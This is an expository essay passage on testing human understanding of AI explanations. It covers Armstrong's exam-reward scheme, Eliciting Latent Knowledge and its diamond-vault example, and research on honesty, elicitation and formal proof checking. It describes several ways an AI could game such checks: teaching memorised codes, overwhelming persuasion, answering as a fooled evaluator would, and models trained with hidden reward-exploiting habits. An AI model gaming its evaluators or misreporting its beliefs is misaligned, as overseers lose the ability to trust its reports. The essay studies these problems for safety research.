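To test whether the person has learned the concept, they propose showing the person new examples and asking them to predict the machine's verdict on each. They define a concept as a function f that takes an input x, and perhaps an output y, and returns a value c. For example, f might return "yes" whenever the machine would rate a reply as good. The person sees x and y and predicts c, and the examiner compares the prediction with f(x, y).

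If this scheme were applied to AlphaZero, the grandmasters would look at a position and say whether a particular concept was present, instead of finding a move as they did in the original test. The researchers could mix positions from several concepts and ask the players to sort them. A player who had only become more willing to try strange moves would do badly, since all the positions call for strange moves. The weakness is that the answer key would come from a direction in AlphaZero's network. If that direction doesn't correspond to a single idea, a player might fail because there was nothing to understand.

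When nobody can look up the AI's answer, Kim and colleagues instead measure success at the task the knowledge was meant to help with, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating rises. If the person's goal is to improve the AI, changing its behaviour in the way they intended is concrete evidence that they understand it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may only measure the improvement in the AI. An engineer who pastes in a change the AI suggested will get the same improvement as one who knows why the change works.

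All of these are proxies for a person's mental model of the machine, the inner picture they use to reason about it. The paper aims to improve that model but concedes that "directly evaluating these mental models is impossible". This concession is sensible and applies to every comprehension check, including a school exam. The choice of proxy therefore determines how much a pass shows about understanding, and the paper leaves that choice to each application.

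Conversation also makes the tests harder to run well. The person's replies shape the lesson, so two people who talk to the same AI receive different lessons, and a researcher can't easily tell which part of a lesson helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models, which are quick and cheap, as stand-ins for people during development. But the AI predictors in Hong and Roth's experiment often disagreed with the human ones, so a lesson that works on a stand-in may not work on a person.

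The proposal also relies on the AI's cooperation. The paper says that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool if a model deliberately deceives people, and that methods which examine a model's internals directly may suit high-stakes uses better. It also suggests combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internals, so that researchers can compare its explanations with what changed.

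A dishonest teacher could also cause an examiner to misjudge the pupil. If AlphaZero had shown the grandmasters misleading continuations in the second phase and then played its real moves in the third, their scores would probably have stayed low. An examiner looking only at the scores would have concluded that the ideas were too hard for people. In chess, she could play out the continuations and discover that they were bad. The pharmacist's colleague would have no quick way to tell a poor pupil from a dishonest teacher, because nobody else knows the relation and there would be no results for ten years.

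## Rewarding an AI when its listener passes an exam

If the pharmacist's colleague can't tell a poor pupil from a dishonest teacher, the hospital could still try to give the AI a reason to teach well. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to do this in *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017). After the AI explains something, the person takes an exam on it, and the AI gets a reward if the person passes. The reward is a score that the AI is designed to maximize.

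GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, dates the post to 6 February 2017. The post clarifies Armstrong's *Humans as a truth channel*, published five days earlier, which began with a simpler idea. One AI would send facts to another through a person, and if the facts arrived intact, that would show the person had understood them. Armstrong pointed out that this fails because a messenger can deliver a letter without being able to read it, and the exam is meant to fix this problem.

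Armstrong thinks that getting a true statement out of an AI is comparatively easy, since the AI can report some formal property of its own model. But a true statement can mislead, as when an AI says that a plan will reduce cancer and leaves out that it does so by killing everyone. It can also be incomprehensible, like his mock finding about ratios of proteins and "the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit". So he wants to reward the AI for what the person can do after the explanation. He grants that exams don't capture everything about understanding, but doubts that anyone has understood something better if they can't answer any new questions about it.

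### How the exam works

In the hospital, the scheme would go like this:

1. Two AIs start with the same beliefs about drugs and patients, called their prior. One will be the teacher. The other will be what Armstrong compares to an exam invigilator, who explains what the questions mean.
2. The hospital fixes a huge set of yes-or-no questions. Given the prior, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely for each question, and the set also contains each question's negation.
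3. The teacher studies new patient records, finds the relation among the laboratory values, and updates its beliefs.
4. The teacher explains to the pharmacist what it has learned.
5. A random draw picks one question, and the invigilator puts it into words that the pharmacist can follow.
6. The pharmacist answers yes or no. If he is right, both AIs get a reward.

The invigilator is needed because the original questions are formal statements that a person couldn't read. One such question might be whether a formula with 40 laboratory values is greater than zero. The invigilator might turn this into "Two patients differ only in their sodium. Does the one with more sodium need the larger dose?" Armstrong says the scheme wouldn't need a second AI if people could understand the original questions.

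Most of the rules are there to stop the AIs from earning the reward without teaching anything.

| Rule | Cheating that it blocks |
| --- | --- |
| The question comes from a huge set, at random | The teacher drills the pharmacist in a few answers |
| The teacher doesn't know the question in advance and can't advise him once he has it | The teacher tells him what to say |
| The invigilator hasn't seen the new records | The invigilator words the question so that it gives away the answer |
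| The invigilator learns nothing from the pharmacist | The invigilator gets the lesson out of him, works out the answer and tells him |
| "Yes" and "no" are about equally likely under the prior | The invigilator hints at the answer that was already more likely |
| Every question has its negation in the set | The teacher tells him always to say "no" |

An exam after every lesson would be tedious, so Armstrong would hold one only occasionally and without warning. The earlier post suggests about one time in a thousand. This works only if the teacher can't predict which lessons will end in an exam, because it would have no reason to teach well when it knew there wouldn't be one.

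### Why one question is enough for an incentive

Teaching to the test is a familiar problem in schools. Graham recalls in *The Lesson to Unlearn* that he worked by far the hardest at college when studying for a test, although in theory nobody should need to prepare for one any more than for a blood test. In Armstrong's scheme the teacher gets the reward, so the teacher rather than the student has a reason to aim at the test.

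The random draw makes this unprofitable. Suppose the set contains a million questions and their negations, and the teacher has the pharmacist memorise the answers to 1,000 of the million. If the draw picks one of those or its negation, he is right. Otherwise he guesses and is right half the time. His expected score is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005

or 50.05%, compared with 50% for someone who has learned nothing. A lesson that enabled him to answer 80% of all the questions would have an expected score of 80%. The teacher's chance of a reward equals the share of the whole set that the pharmacist would get right, even though he answers only one question. An AI that maximises its expected reward therefore has a reason to teach him as much of the set as it can.

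Making exams rare doesn't change which lesson is best for the teacher, but it shrinks the difference. With one exam per thousand lessons, the good lesson earns the AI only about 0.0003 of a reward more than the drill. If the AI had anything else to gain from a bad lesson, that gain could easily outweigh the difference. The hospital could compensate by making each reward a thousand times larger.

Armstrong has in mind an AI that can work out for itself how its lessons affect its reward. Developers who instead trained an AI by trial and error would need roughly 4,000 exams for each style of teaching to tell reliably whether one that gives 72% correct answers is better than one that gives 70%. At one exam per thousand lessons, that means about four million lessons in each style.

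### Why one question doesn't verify anyone's understanding

A correct exam answer gives the colleague only weak evidence that this pharmacist understood. Someone who guesses is right half the time, so one correct answer is at most twice as likely from a person who understands. If she put the chance that he understood at 50% before the exam, she should now put it at no more than 67%. If she put it at 10%, it should rise to 18% at most. For 999 lessons in a thousand, she has no exam result.

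Train companies similarly inspect a few passengers and fine those without a ticket. The fine gives everyone a reason to buy one, but it doesn't show that a passenger nobody checked has a ticket.

The colleague could ask the pharmacist many more questions and apply the sampling bounds already described, but she would then be verifying his understanding with an ordinary long test. Armstrong's exams can measure how well the AI teaches with little effort. If 400 pharmacists took one exam each and 320 answered correctly, the AI's lessons would probably be producing between 76% and 84% correct answers. That would help the hospital decide whether to keep using the AI, although collecting the results would take 400,000 lessons.

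### Questions that matter to nobody

A commenter on the exam post objected that the plan depends on well-chosen questions and that Armstrong hadn't said how to choose them. A method that systematically covered everything in the AI's model would mostly produce questions about differences that people don't care about. The pharmacist might fail these questions despite broadly understanding the new relation, or pass them without knowing which differences are important. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem.

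It also distorts the incentive. Suppose 1% of the questions are about how patients fare and the rest are about trivial details of the laboratory values. A teacher that taught the pharmacist everything about the patients and nothing else would have an expected score of 50.5%, while one that taught him only the trivia would have an expected score of 99.5%.

Another commenter suggested rewarding a third AI for writing questions that the invigilator rated near 50-50, that the teacher could answer and that the person got wrong. The commenter saw that this wasn't quite right, because people need questions that are hard but not impossible. The AI would do best by writing questions that no person could follow, and the reward doesn't favour questions that matter.

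Armstrong returned to the objection four months later in *Understanding the important facts* (Armstrong, 2017). He contrasts a variable that people care about, such as the presence of free humans, with one they mostly don't, such as the air pressure in Antarctica. He calls a statement accuracy-increasing if hearing it would improve a person's understanding. By his definition, a person understands the important facts about a world if no short accuracy-increasing statement would radically change their view of how good that world is. In his example, the AI has failed to mention that everyone is under the influence of brain slugs. In the hospital, it might have failed to mention that the new doses prevent heart failure but ruin patients' eyesight.

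This is a sensible definition of "important" that doesn't require a list of important topics in advance. But a true statement can also alarm people unnecessarily, so Armstrong suggests ignoring a change of mind if further accuracy-increasing statements would undo it. For example, people alarmed about brain slugs might relax on learning that these are a popular kind of hat for storing backup memories. However, another true statement, perhaps that the manufacturer can edit the memories, might bring the alarm back, and the definition doesn't say when to stop adding statements.

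A worse problem is that a stubborn person passes. If no statement would change the pharmacist's opinion of the new doses, then by this definition he understands the important facts about them, even if he knows nothing. An AI could meet the definition by making people dogmatic. Applying the definition also requires searching through the possible statements and predicting how the person would react to each, and in practice an AI would have to do this.

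### Whether the two AIs can share a prior

The commenter who asked about the choice of questions also doubted that the two AIs could differ only by a known piece of evidence. In a simple case, the hospital could keep a copy of the AI from before it read the new records and use it as the invigilator. But the AI may have learned about a new drug since then, and the invigilator should have that information too. No earlier copy has the drug information without the records, so the hospital would have to build an AI that had never existed. Armstrong thought this was the lesser problem because the scheme at least specifies what information the invigilator should have, which leaves only the implementation. That seems fair, and the hospital could also plan ahead and train two copies on everything except the records it intended to test.

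A different reader had trouble thinking of a subject that suited the scheme. A machine must be able to generate a huge number of formal questions about it, people must be unable to understand them as they stand, and rewording must make them understandable. The reader's examples that met the first two conditions were all like asking whether the 2,356th parameter of some system would exceed 21.783 after a certain time, and no rewording seems likely to help with that. Having some hopeless questions weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the invigilator could make only a tenth of the questions understandable, even a perfect pupil would score 55%.

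### A code in place of a lesson

One objection under the post uses a memory palace, a technique for memorising things by picturing them as objects in a familiar building. The teacher compresses its advice into a short code, which the person memorises as a row of objects. The invigilator then rewords the formal question as something like "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm colour?" The person answers correctly without knowing what the formal question was about.

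Armstrong had objected to a first version of this proposal that the invigilator gets no information from the person, so it would have to give instructions for using a code it had never seen. The commenter answered with the question about the warm colour. The invigilator only needs to know what the teacher would have used the third object to represent, not the colour itself, and two AIs that start out the same may be able to work out each other's choices. Armstrong conceded that this could work if the person was able and willing to cooperate. He thought it brittle, since both AIs must have the exact sequence in mind, and suggested breaking it by making them less certain about each other. He said the big unknown was whether memorised data would do better than something like real understanding once there were more than a billion questions.

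How well a code works depends on how the answers are related. Suppose first that the million answers are unrelated. The teacher could divide the questions into 1,000 groups of 1,000 and have the pharmacist memorise the more common answer in each group. By chance alone, that answer will be right about 51.3% of the time. This gain over guessing is tiny, though it is about 25 times the gain from memorising 1,000 separate answers.

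Now suppose that all million answers follow from ten yes-or-no facts in the new records. The pharmacist memorises ten coloured objects, one for each fact. The invigilator doesn't know the facts, but it knows how each question depends on them, so it can ask, "Are the third and seventh objects the same colour?" The pharmacist gets every question right, and he would do just as well on a billion. So a larger set of questions doesn't protect against a code when the subject has a simple structure, which is also when people have the best chance of understanding the subject.

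A further comment raised the more general worry that the AI could teach a compressed lookup table, and that making a table easy to memorise has nothing to do with understanding. The reply was that the table has to run on a human mind, and understanding helps people run it. This is true on the ward, where the pharmacist has to get from a patient's chart to a dose by himself, but not in the exam with the coloured objects, because the invigilator has already done the reasoning that connects the ten facts to the dose.

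The hospital could have someone read the reworded questions and reject any that aren't about patients, which would catch the coloured objects but perhaps not a subtler code. It could also follow Armstrong's suggestion and use an invigilator from a different company. Neither AI could then be sure what code the other would choose, and plain English might become the safest way to get the reward. But two AIs from different companies are less likely to share a prior, which the scheme also needs.

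### The teacher's own beliefs as the answer key

The scheme also needs somebody to decide whether "yes" was right. A reader of *Humans as a truth channel* objected that nothing in the scheme ties the explanation to reality. The AI could explain something easy, and the person would answer every question about it correctly. The reader added that if people already trusted the AI, they wouldn't need a second one, because the first could quiz the person itself.

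Armstrong replied that neither AI chooses the questions, and that the reward depends on whether the person's answer is accurate, "or at least accurate-according-to-the-first-AI's-estimate". If only the first AI has found a relation, its estimate is the only answer key. The exam then measures whether the pharmacist can predict what the AI believes, so it is a simulatability test of the AI's beliefs rather than its advice. If pharmacists do well, the AI has passed on its beliefs, which may be false.

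When the answer key contains the AI's mistakes, a pharmacist who shares those mistakes will outscore one who knows better. The AI could therefore increase its reward by persuading the better-informed pharmacist to abandon correct beliefs.

The reader's worry about easy explanations is also partly justified. The true relation might be so complicated that pharmacists would get only 75% of the questions right after the best possible lesson, while a simple false rule would get them to 98%. In Armstrong's formal version, the teacher can't adopt the false rule to raise scores, because the prior and the evidence determine what it believes. But if the same neural network forms the beliefs and gives the lessons, training it on exam results might gradually push it towards beliefs that are easy to teach.

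Armstrong's exam also can't distinguish a good explanation from overwhelming persuasion, since an AI that could convince anyone of anything would do extremely well on it. *Hacking humans* (Armstrong, 2017) lists three meanings of an AI hacking a person: getting them to do a specific thing, changing what they value, or overwhelming their independence so completely that they become a weak extension of the AI. In a comment there, Armstrong says that with reasonable precautions the truth-channel scheme withstands the first two but is vulnerable to the third. He adds that if an AI could convince any person of any belief under certain conditions, people's beliefs under those conditions would be unlikely to track the truth.

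The hospital could use blood tests to mark some answers. This would give the AI a reason to teach the truth about digoxin levels, but not about results that take ten years to appear. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) still describes even ensuring that an AI's answers are informative or accurate as an unsolved problem.

Another AI could mark the exam, so that the teacher doesn't supply its own answer key, but this AI would have to know about the relation, and the colleague would need grounds for believing that it did. A copy of the teacher would have the same false beliefs. An AI that knew less might mark the pharmacist down for a correct answer that it didn't understand. A separately built AI that knew as much would be better, and its agreement with the teacher would be some evidence that both were right, though weaker evidence if they had learned from the same flawed records.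 It would also have to mark honestly, and the colleague would need some way to find out whether it was reporting what it believed. She would then face the same problem that began the answer-key branch, with an AI in place of the professor she used to trust.

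## When only the AI knows the answers

The colleague would have an answer key for the new relation if she could get the AI to report what it believes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train an AI to report its latent knowledge, which is what it has worked out but doesn't reveal in its output. They wanted a method that would work however the AI came to represent the world, but for every method they considered, they could describe a case in which it would fail.

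### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many machines to stop thieves, and people watch through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given plan of action. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. The plans are too complicated for anyone to follow.

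A plan can make the diamond look safe on video by keeping it safe, but also by swapping it for a fake or putting a picture in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly in the last two cases, the AI has to take the swap or the picture into account, so the information people need is somewhere inside it.

The obvious way to get this information out of the predictor is to add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

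Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's conclusion about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator uses the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case correctly? |
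| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hangs a crooked picture over the camera, then takes it | An obvious picture of the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake, unseen | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | No |

The reporters give the same answers in the first three cases, so training scores them equally. They disagree only about the perfect fake, and people can't label that case correctly. If that case got into the training data, people would label it "yes" and training would favour the human simulator. Any other labelling mistake the simulator can predict would favour it too.

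Training might still produce the direct translator. Looking up what the predictor has already computed seems simpler than imitating a whole person, so developers could try penalising complicated reporters. Christiano and colleagues reply that imitating a person is equally complex however large the predictor is, whereas translation may get more complex as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. If the predictor tracks atoms, a translator needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a room. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the translator.

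### Teaching people what the AI knows

To make such arguments precise, Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the people as reasoning with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node stands for a fact and arrows show which facts depend on which. They then play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it fails.

In one of the builder's proposals, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. This resembles the trials with withheld answer keys, since the operator knows something the watchers don't. The proposal defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary watcher, but not one that simulates an extremely thorough watcher who checks every trick any person could have thought of. The second reporter would fail only later, if the AI used a trick that depended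 on physics no human knows.

The builder next proposes to improve what people know. AI assistants would help them do science, which here includes studying, weighing arguments and running experiments. The people would then use their new knowledge to operate the vault and label cases that used to be too hard for them. A reporter that simulated people as they were before would get these cases wrong, so training would rule it out.

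This is the proposal that matters most for comprehension checks, because it amounts to having the AI teach the examiner. The breaker's answer goes as follows:

1. The predictor learned by gradient descent, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody has to understand the adjustments.
2. People learn through changes that they understand, even when an AI helps them.
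3. The two processes may need very different amounts of effort to reach the same knowledge, and for some knowledge gradient descent may be far cheaper.
4. An assistant good enough to teach people everything the predictor knows might therefore take much more computation to train than the predictor did.
5. On a budget only slightly larger than the predictor's, people would learn part of what it knows and miss the rest.
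6. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would answer every question they could check correctly. It would still give a false answer if the AI tampered with the camera using knowledge they had missed.

Christiano and colleagues use AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an intuitive example. Training a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might cost far more than training a better version of AlphaFold. Biologists might then have excellent predictions without understanding where they came from.

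The builder can reply that people should adopt the predictor's network outright, or the best network that a search can find. But the best network might have no node for "diamond" or "thief", so the people using it couldn't say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues think that people who studied such a network for long enough might see how it corresponds to familiar things, and that the answer might "click into place". They aren't satisfied with this hope and want a description of how people would know they had the right correspondence. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth supports their caution, since people can also feel that something has clicked into place when they have misunderstood it.

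### What the counterexample assumes

The main assumption is that some useful knowledge is easy to train into a network but hard to teach to people. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible but don't claim to have proved it. They say the builder would have a valid reply if someone could show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. The AlphaZero study doesn't settle the question because nobody tested what the grandmasters could learn from a year of lessons.

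They also model human learning as changes to a Bayesian network, and invite the builder to name anything important that this leaves out. One such omission may be learning by practice. A radiologist who has seen 50,000 scans may recognise a tumour without being able to say how. This kind of learning looks more like gradient descent than like following an argument. If people can absorb an AI's knowledge this way, steps 2 and 3 are weaker than they seem, but an examiner would then have to test a pupil who can't explain his answers.

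The counterexample's force also depends on the budget. Christiano and colleagues require a method that costs little more than training the AI without it, because developers might otherwise skip it. A hospital with a single new relation to understand could spend years on it, so the counterexample has much less force there than against an AI that finds a new relation every day.

Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favour, that the assistants are honest and explain things as well as they can. Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, an earlier page from Christiano's blog, considers what happens without this assumption. It starts by defining an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AIs would write these explanations to be as compelling as possible rather than honest.

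The definition works only if people can reliably tell good actions from bad ones by such explanations alone. This severe condition can fail, as suggested by the experiment in which people accepted more wrong answers after an AI's training. A comprehension check wouldn't help, since people can understand a bad argument. Arbital proposes studying the problem with human experts in place of the AI. For example, an undergraduate might try to predict the result of a new physics experiment with help from physicists who care about neither the student nor the truth. The student could control only what the physicists are rewarded for, perhaps by paying whichever of two opposing physicists was more persuasive. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because human experts may be poor liars or too polite to exploit the rules, and an AI may think in ways much stranger to us than a physicist does.

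### When the examiner's key comes from a human simulator

In the hospital, the blood test corresponds to the camera. Suppose the AI has learned that the digoxin test reads too low when three laboratory values form a certain pattern (invented for this example). A patient with this pattern can have a dangerous amount of digoxin in the blood despite a reassuring test result. The colleague trusts the test, as everyone does. The hospital has trained a reporter on patients whose condition she was sure about, and she now uses its answers as her key.

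She asks two pharmacists whether the digoxin level is safe in each of 20 patients, all with reassuring test results. Five of the patients have the pattern and are in danger. One pharmacist has learned the pattern, and the other trusts the test.

| Pharmacist | Score if the key comes from a direct translator | Score if the key comes from a human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has learned the pattern | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
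| Trusts the blood test | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

If the pass mark is 16, the pharmacist who has learned the truth fails when graded with the human simulator's key, and the one who shares the colleague's false belief passes. The key in Armstrong's exam could be wrong because the AI was mistaken, but this key is wrong even though the AI has the right answer.

Better questions would make this problem worse. Since the check is meant to test the new relation, the colleague might sensibly ask only about patients with the pattern. The pharmacist who has learned it would then score 0 out of 20, and the one who hasn't would score 20. The colleague wouldn't notice anything wrong, because the key would always match her opinion.

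The damage depends on whose beliefs the reporter simulates. If AI assistants have already taught the colleague the pattern, a reporter that simulates her will mark both pharmacists correctly. The reporter in the breaker's counterexample simulates the best understanding that people can reach with AI help. Its answer key would wrongly fail only someone who understood more, perhaps through luck or unusual talent. But it would pass everyone who had absorbed any remaining mistakes, and the colleague couldn't tell how many mistakes there were.

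Even a direct translator would give her only part of an answer key. Christiano et al. aim for what they call narrow elicitation, in which the AI honestly answers questions that people already understand but doesn't have to explain new concepts. An AI that knew about viruses, for instance, wouldn't have to explain them to people who blame influenza on bad air. So the colleague could find out which patients were in danger and test whether the pharmacist could pick them out. But she would have no answer key for why the pattern matters, and a pharmacist who had only memorised the three values would pass her test.

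### The 2022 prizes

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had published the report, offered prizes for new proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 each and another 24 received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it got past the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

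Some proposals would have helped the colleague notice that her answer key never surprised her. Given the same video, a human simulator always gives the same answer, while a direct translator's answer depends on what happened. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, but a reporter can also produce variety by choosing at random among the accounts of events that fit the video. So an answer key that sometimes contradicts the colleague might be honest, or it might just be random where she can't check it.

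Another suggestion was to reward a reporter if its answers help people predict what the camera will show next. This resembles tests that score an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions, but here it rewards the wrong reporter. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left a fake. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, so a person who doesn't know about the fake wrongly predicts an empty pedestal. The human simulator reports that the diamond is there, and the person predicts the video correctly. In the hospital, someone told only that a patient's digoxin level is dangerous would expect a high test result, and would be wrong for the same reason.

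Another proposal was to train a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might instead learn to imitate an evaluator only somewhat better than any in the training data, who could still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with the evaluator's level doesn't clearly help, because the reporter may learn how real evaluators at each level behave and then behave unpredictably when asked to answer at a level no real evaluator has reached.

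*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains a model on judgements made under better and worse oversight, then asks the model to predict an ideal evaluator's judgement. The 2022 objection seems to apply here too. No ideal evaluator has ever marked a pharmacist's exam, so there is nothing to compare the model's guess with.

### When an honest answer is a true one

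*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. In the hospital's diagram, arrows would run from the laboratory values to the AI's answer, but none would run from the patient's true digoxin level to the reward, because nobody who marks the answers can see it.

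An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the AI's own best guess. Formally, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every other possible answer ŷ

where the probabilities are the AI's own. If the AI gives a 60% chance that a patient is in danger, the honest answer is "in danger", even if the patient turns out to be fine. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on his linesmen. If they mislead him, his call is honest but false. A second referee wrongly suspects that his excellent linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores them and makes an honest mistake of his own.

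They prove that honest and truthful answers coincide under two conditions. The AI's observations must be enough to determine the right answer, which is not true of the first referee. The AI must also be capable enough to have learned how its environment works, which is not true of the second. The proof also assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward. These conditions would often not hold in the hospital. Laboratory values rarely settle whether a patient will come to harm, and if a pharmacist changes the dose because of the AI's answer, the answer affects the patient. An honest AI would therefore give the colleague an answer key with some errors.

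She also needs the AI to be honest, and that depends heavily on the kind of mistakes she makes. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that a patient is in danger. If the colleague marks carefully but slips at random 5% of the time, she will accept "in danger" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the AI still does best by answering honestly. If she always trusts a reassuring blood test, she will accept "safe" every time, and the AI does best by saying "safe". Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes predictable mistakes like this in training, every AI that maximises its training reward will answer as the evaluator would, even against its own beliefs.

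Marking every training case correctly doesn't remove the risk. Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the AIs that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem generalizes the table of vault cases, since rewarding the truth is the same as rewarding agreement with the evaluator whenever the evaluator is right.

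The title is rather stronger than the theorem. Friedl and colleagues show that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, but they don't show that a dishonest AI is likely. A method that favoured simpler reporters, or examined the AI's internal calculations, might select for honesty. They also assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so they set aside the case in which the AI has no concept of a diamond. That makes the result more worrying, because the problem arises even when the AI shares our concepts.

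### Experiments on drawing out what models know

If human labels favour the human simulator, developers could try to do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for getting answers from a language model without human labels. To show where the method fails, the researchers pretended to prefer whichever poem in a pair mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun had nothing to do with how it judged poems. Without labels, developers have to hope that the concept they want is already natural to the model. Both "true" and "what a doctor would say" may be such concepts, so the method might elicit either one.

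Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests made these methods look better than they are. In the usual test data, truth is what stands out most to the model, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has a clear answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. No method did reliably well on any of the datasets, including methods that used no labels and methods that, like the vault's reporter, learned from easy cases. Combining methods helped only partly. A hospital's records would probably lack all three properties, because they are full of doctors' opinions, most patients in them are not in danger, and some questions about them have no definite answer.

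*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trains a model to switch into an honest persona that reports on the model's own behaviour. The researchers tested this on a model that Anthropic had trained to have hidden habits, such as exploiting invented flaws in how its answers were scored. The persona detected these habits with 96% accuracy, and often reported them even when the conversation contained only an instruction to talk about itself. The researchers acknowledge that it may have relied partly on shortcuts learned from its training data, which another model had written.

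This is evidence that a model can report things about itself that an outside observer couldn't see. But the researchers could calculate the 96% only because they already knew the model's habits. The colleague has no list of what the hospital's AI has learned about digoxin. If its honest persona told her that the blood test was perfectly reliable, she would expect the same answer from a human simulator.

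## Mathematical proofs that a computer has checked

The colleague cannot confirm what the hospital's AI reports about digoxin, however honest it sounds. She would be better off if the AI claimed to have proved a theorem, because a proof's steps can be checked without trusting whoever wrote them. A proof assistant is software that checks those steps mechanically. Mathematicians and AI companies now often use one called Lean, which appears to end the regress of examiners without needing an expert.

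### How a small program checks every step

Long proofs used to depend on human referees, who sometimes gave up. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

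To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in ordinary programming, and a proof as a program of that type. Checking the proof then means checking that the program has the right type. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even goes roughly like this:

1. *a* is even, so by definition there is a whole number *j* with *a* = 2*j*.
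2. *b* is even, so there is a whole number *k* with *b* = 2*k*.
3. By substitution, *a* + *b* = 2*j* + 2*k*.
4. By the distributive law, 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*).
5. *j* + *k* is a whole number, so *a* + *b* is even by definition.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks a proof, and at each step it only has to compare symbols with a rule. A person or an AI may find the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel rejects the result if any step breaks a rule. Users have to trust the kernel, a few axioms and the computer. They can reduce the trust required by running the proof through a second kernel that other programmers wrote.

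The kernel can reject a bad proof in number theory even though it contains no expertise in number theory. This is a counterexample of sorts to Socrates' view that only a doctor could tell a real doctor from a false one. Somebody still has to understand the kernel, but the same program checks every proof, so people can examine it once and very carefully. For the correctness of a formal proof, this ends the regress about as well as anything could.

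Lean could establish that a dosing program never orders more than a certain amount, given some assumptions about its inputs, but it couldn't establish the facts of pharmacology. Researchers had to learn from patients, for example, that amiodarone slows the removal of digoxin.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes "even" as a condition on the remainder after division by 2, but types 2 where they should have typed 0:

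for every natural number *n*, if *n* > 2 and *n* mod 2 = 2, then *n* = *p* + *q* for some primes *p* and *q*

This has a very short proof. The remainder after division by 2 is always 0 or 1, so no number satisfies the second condition. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel accepts the conclusion. Almost the same proof would show that *n* is never the sum of two primes.

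The author could catch this slip by asking Lean to prove that some number, such as 4, meets the conditions. That test would miss other slips. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Someone might write this as "for every *N* there are primes *p* and *q* above *N* that differ by at most 2". This version allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, so it follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A reader has to know what the conjecture is about to notice the problem.

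Even careful people make mistakes fairly often when they formalise theorem statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised 50 statements by hand and reviewed them, then had AI models audit the results. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven, the formalisation was fine, but the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. By 2 October 2026, a larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 statements and had 511 merged fixes to incorrect ones. By then, automated systems had also produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements, so writing the proof may no longer be the part that most needs a person.

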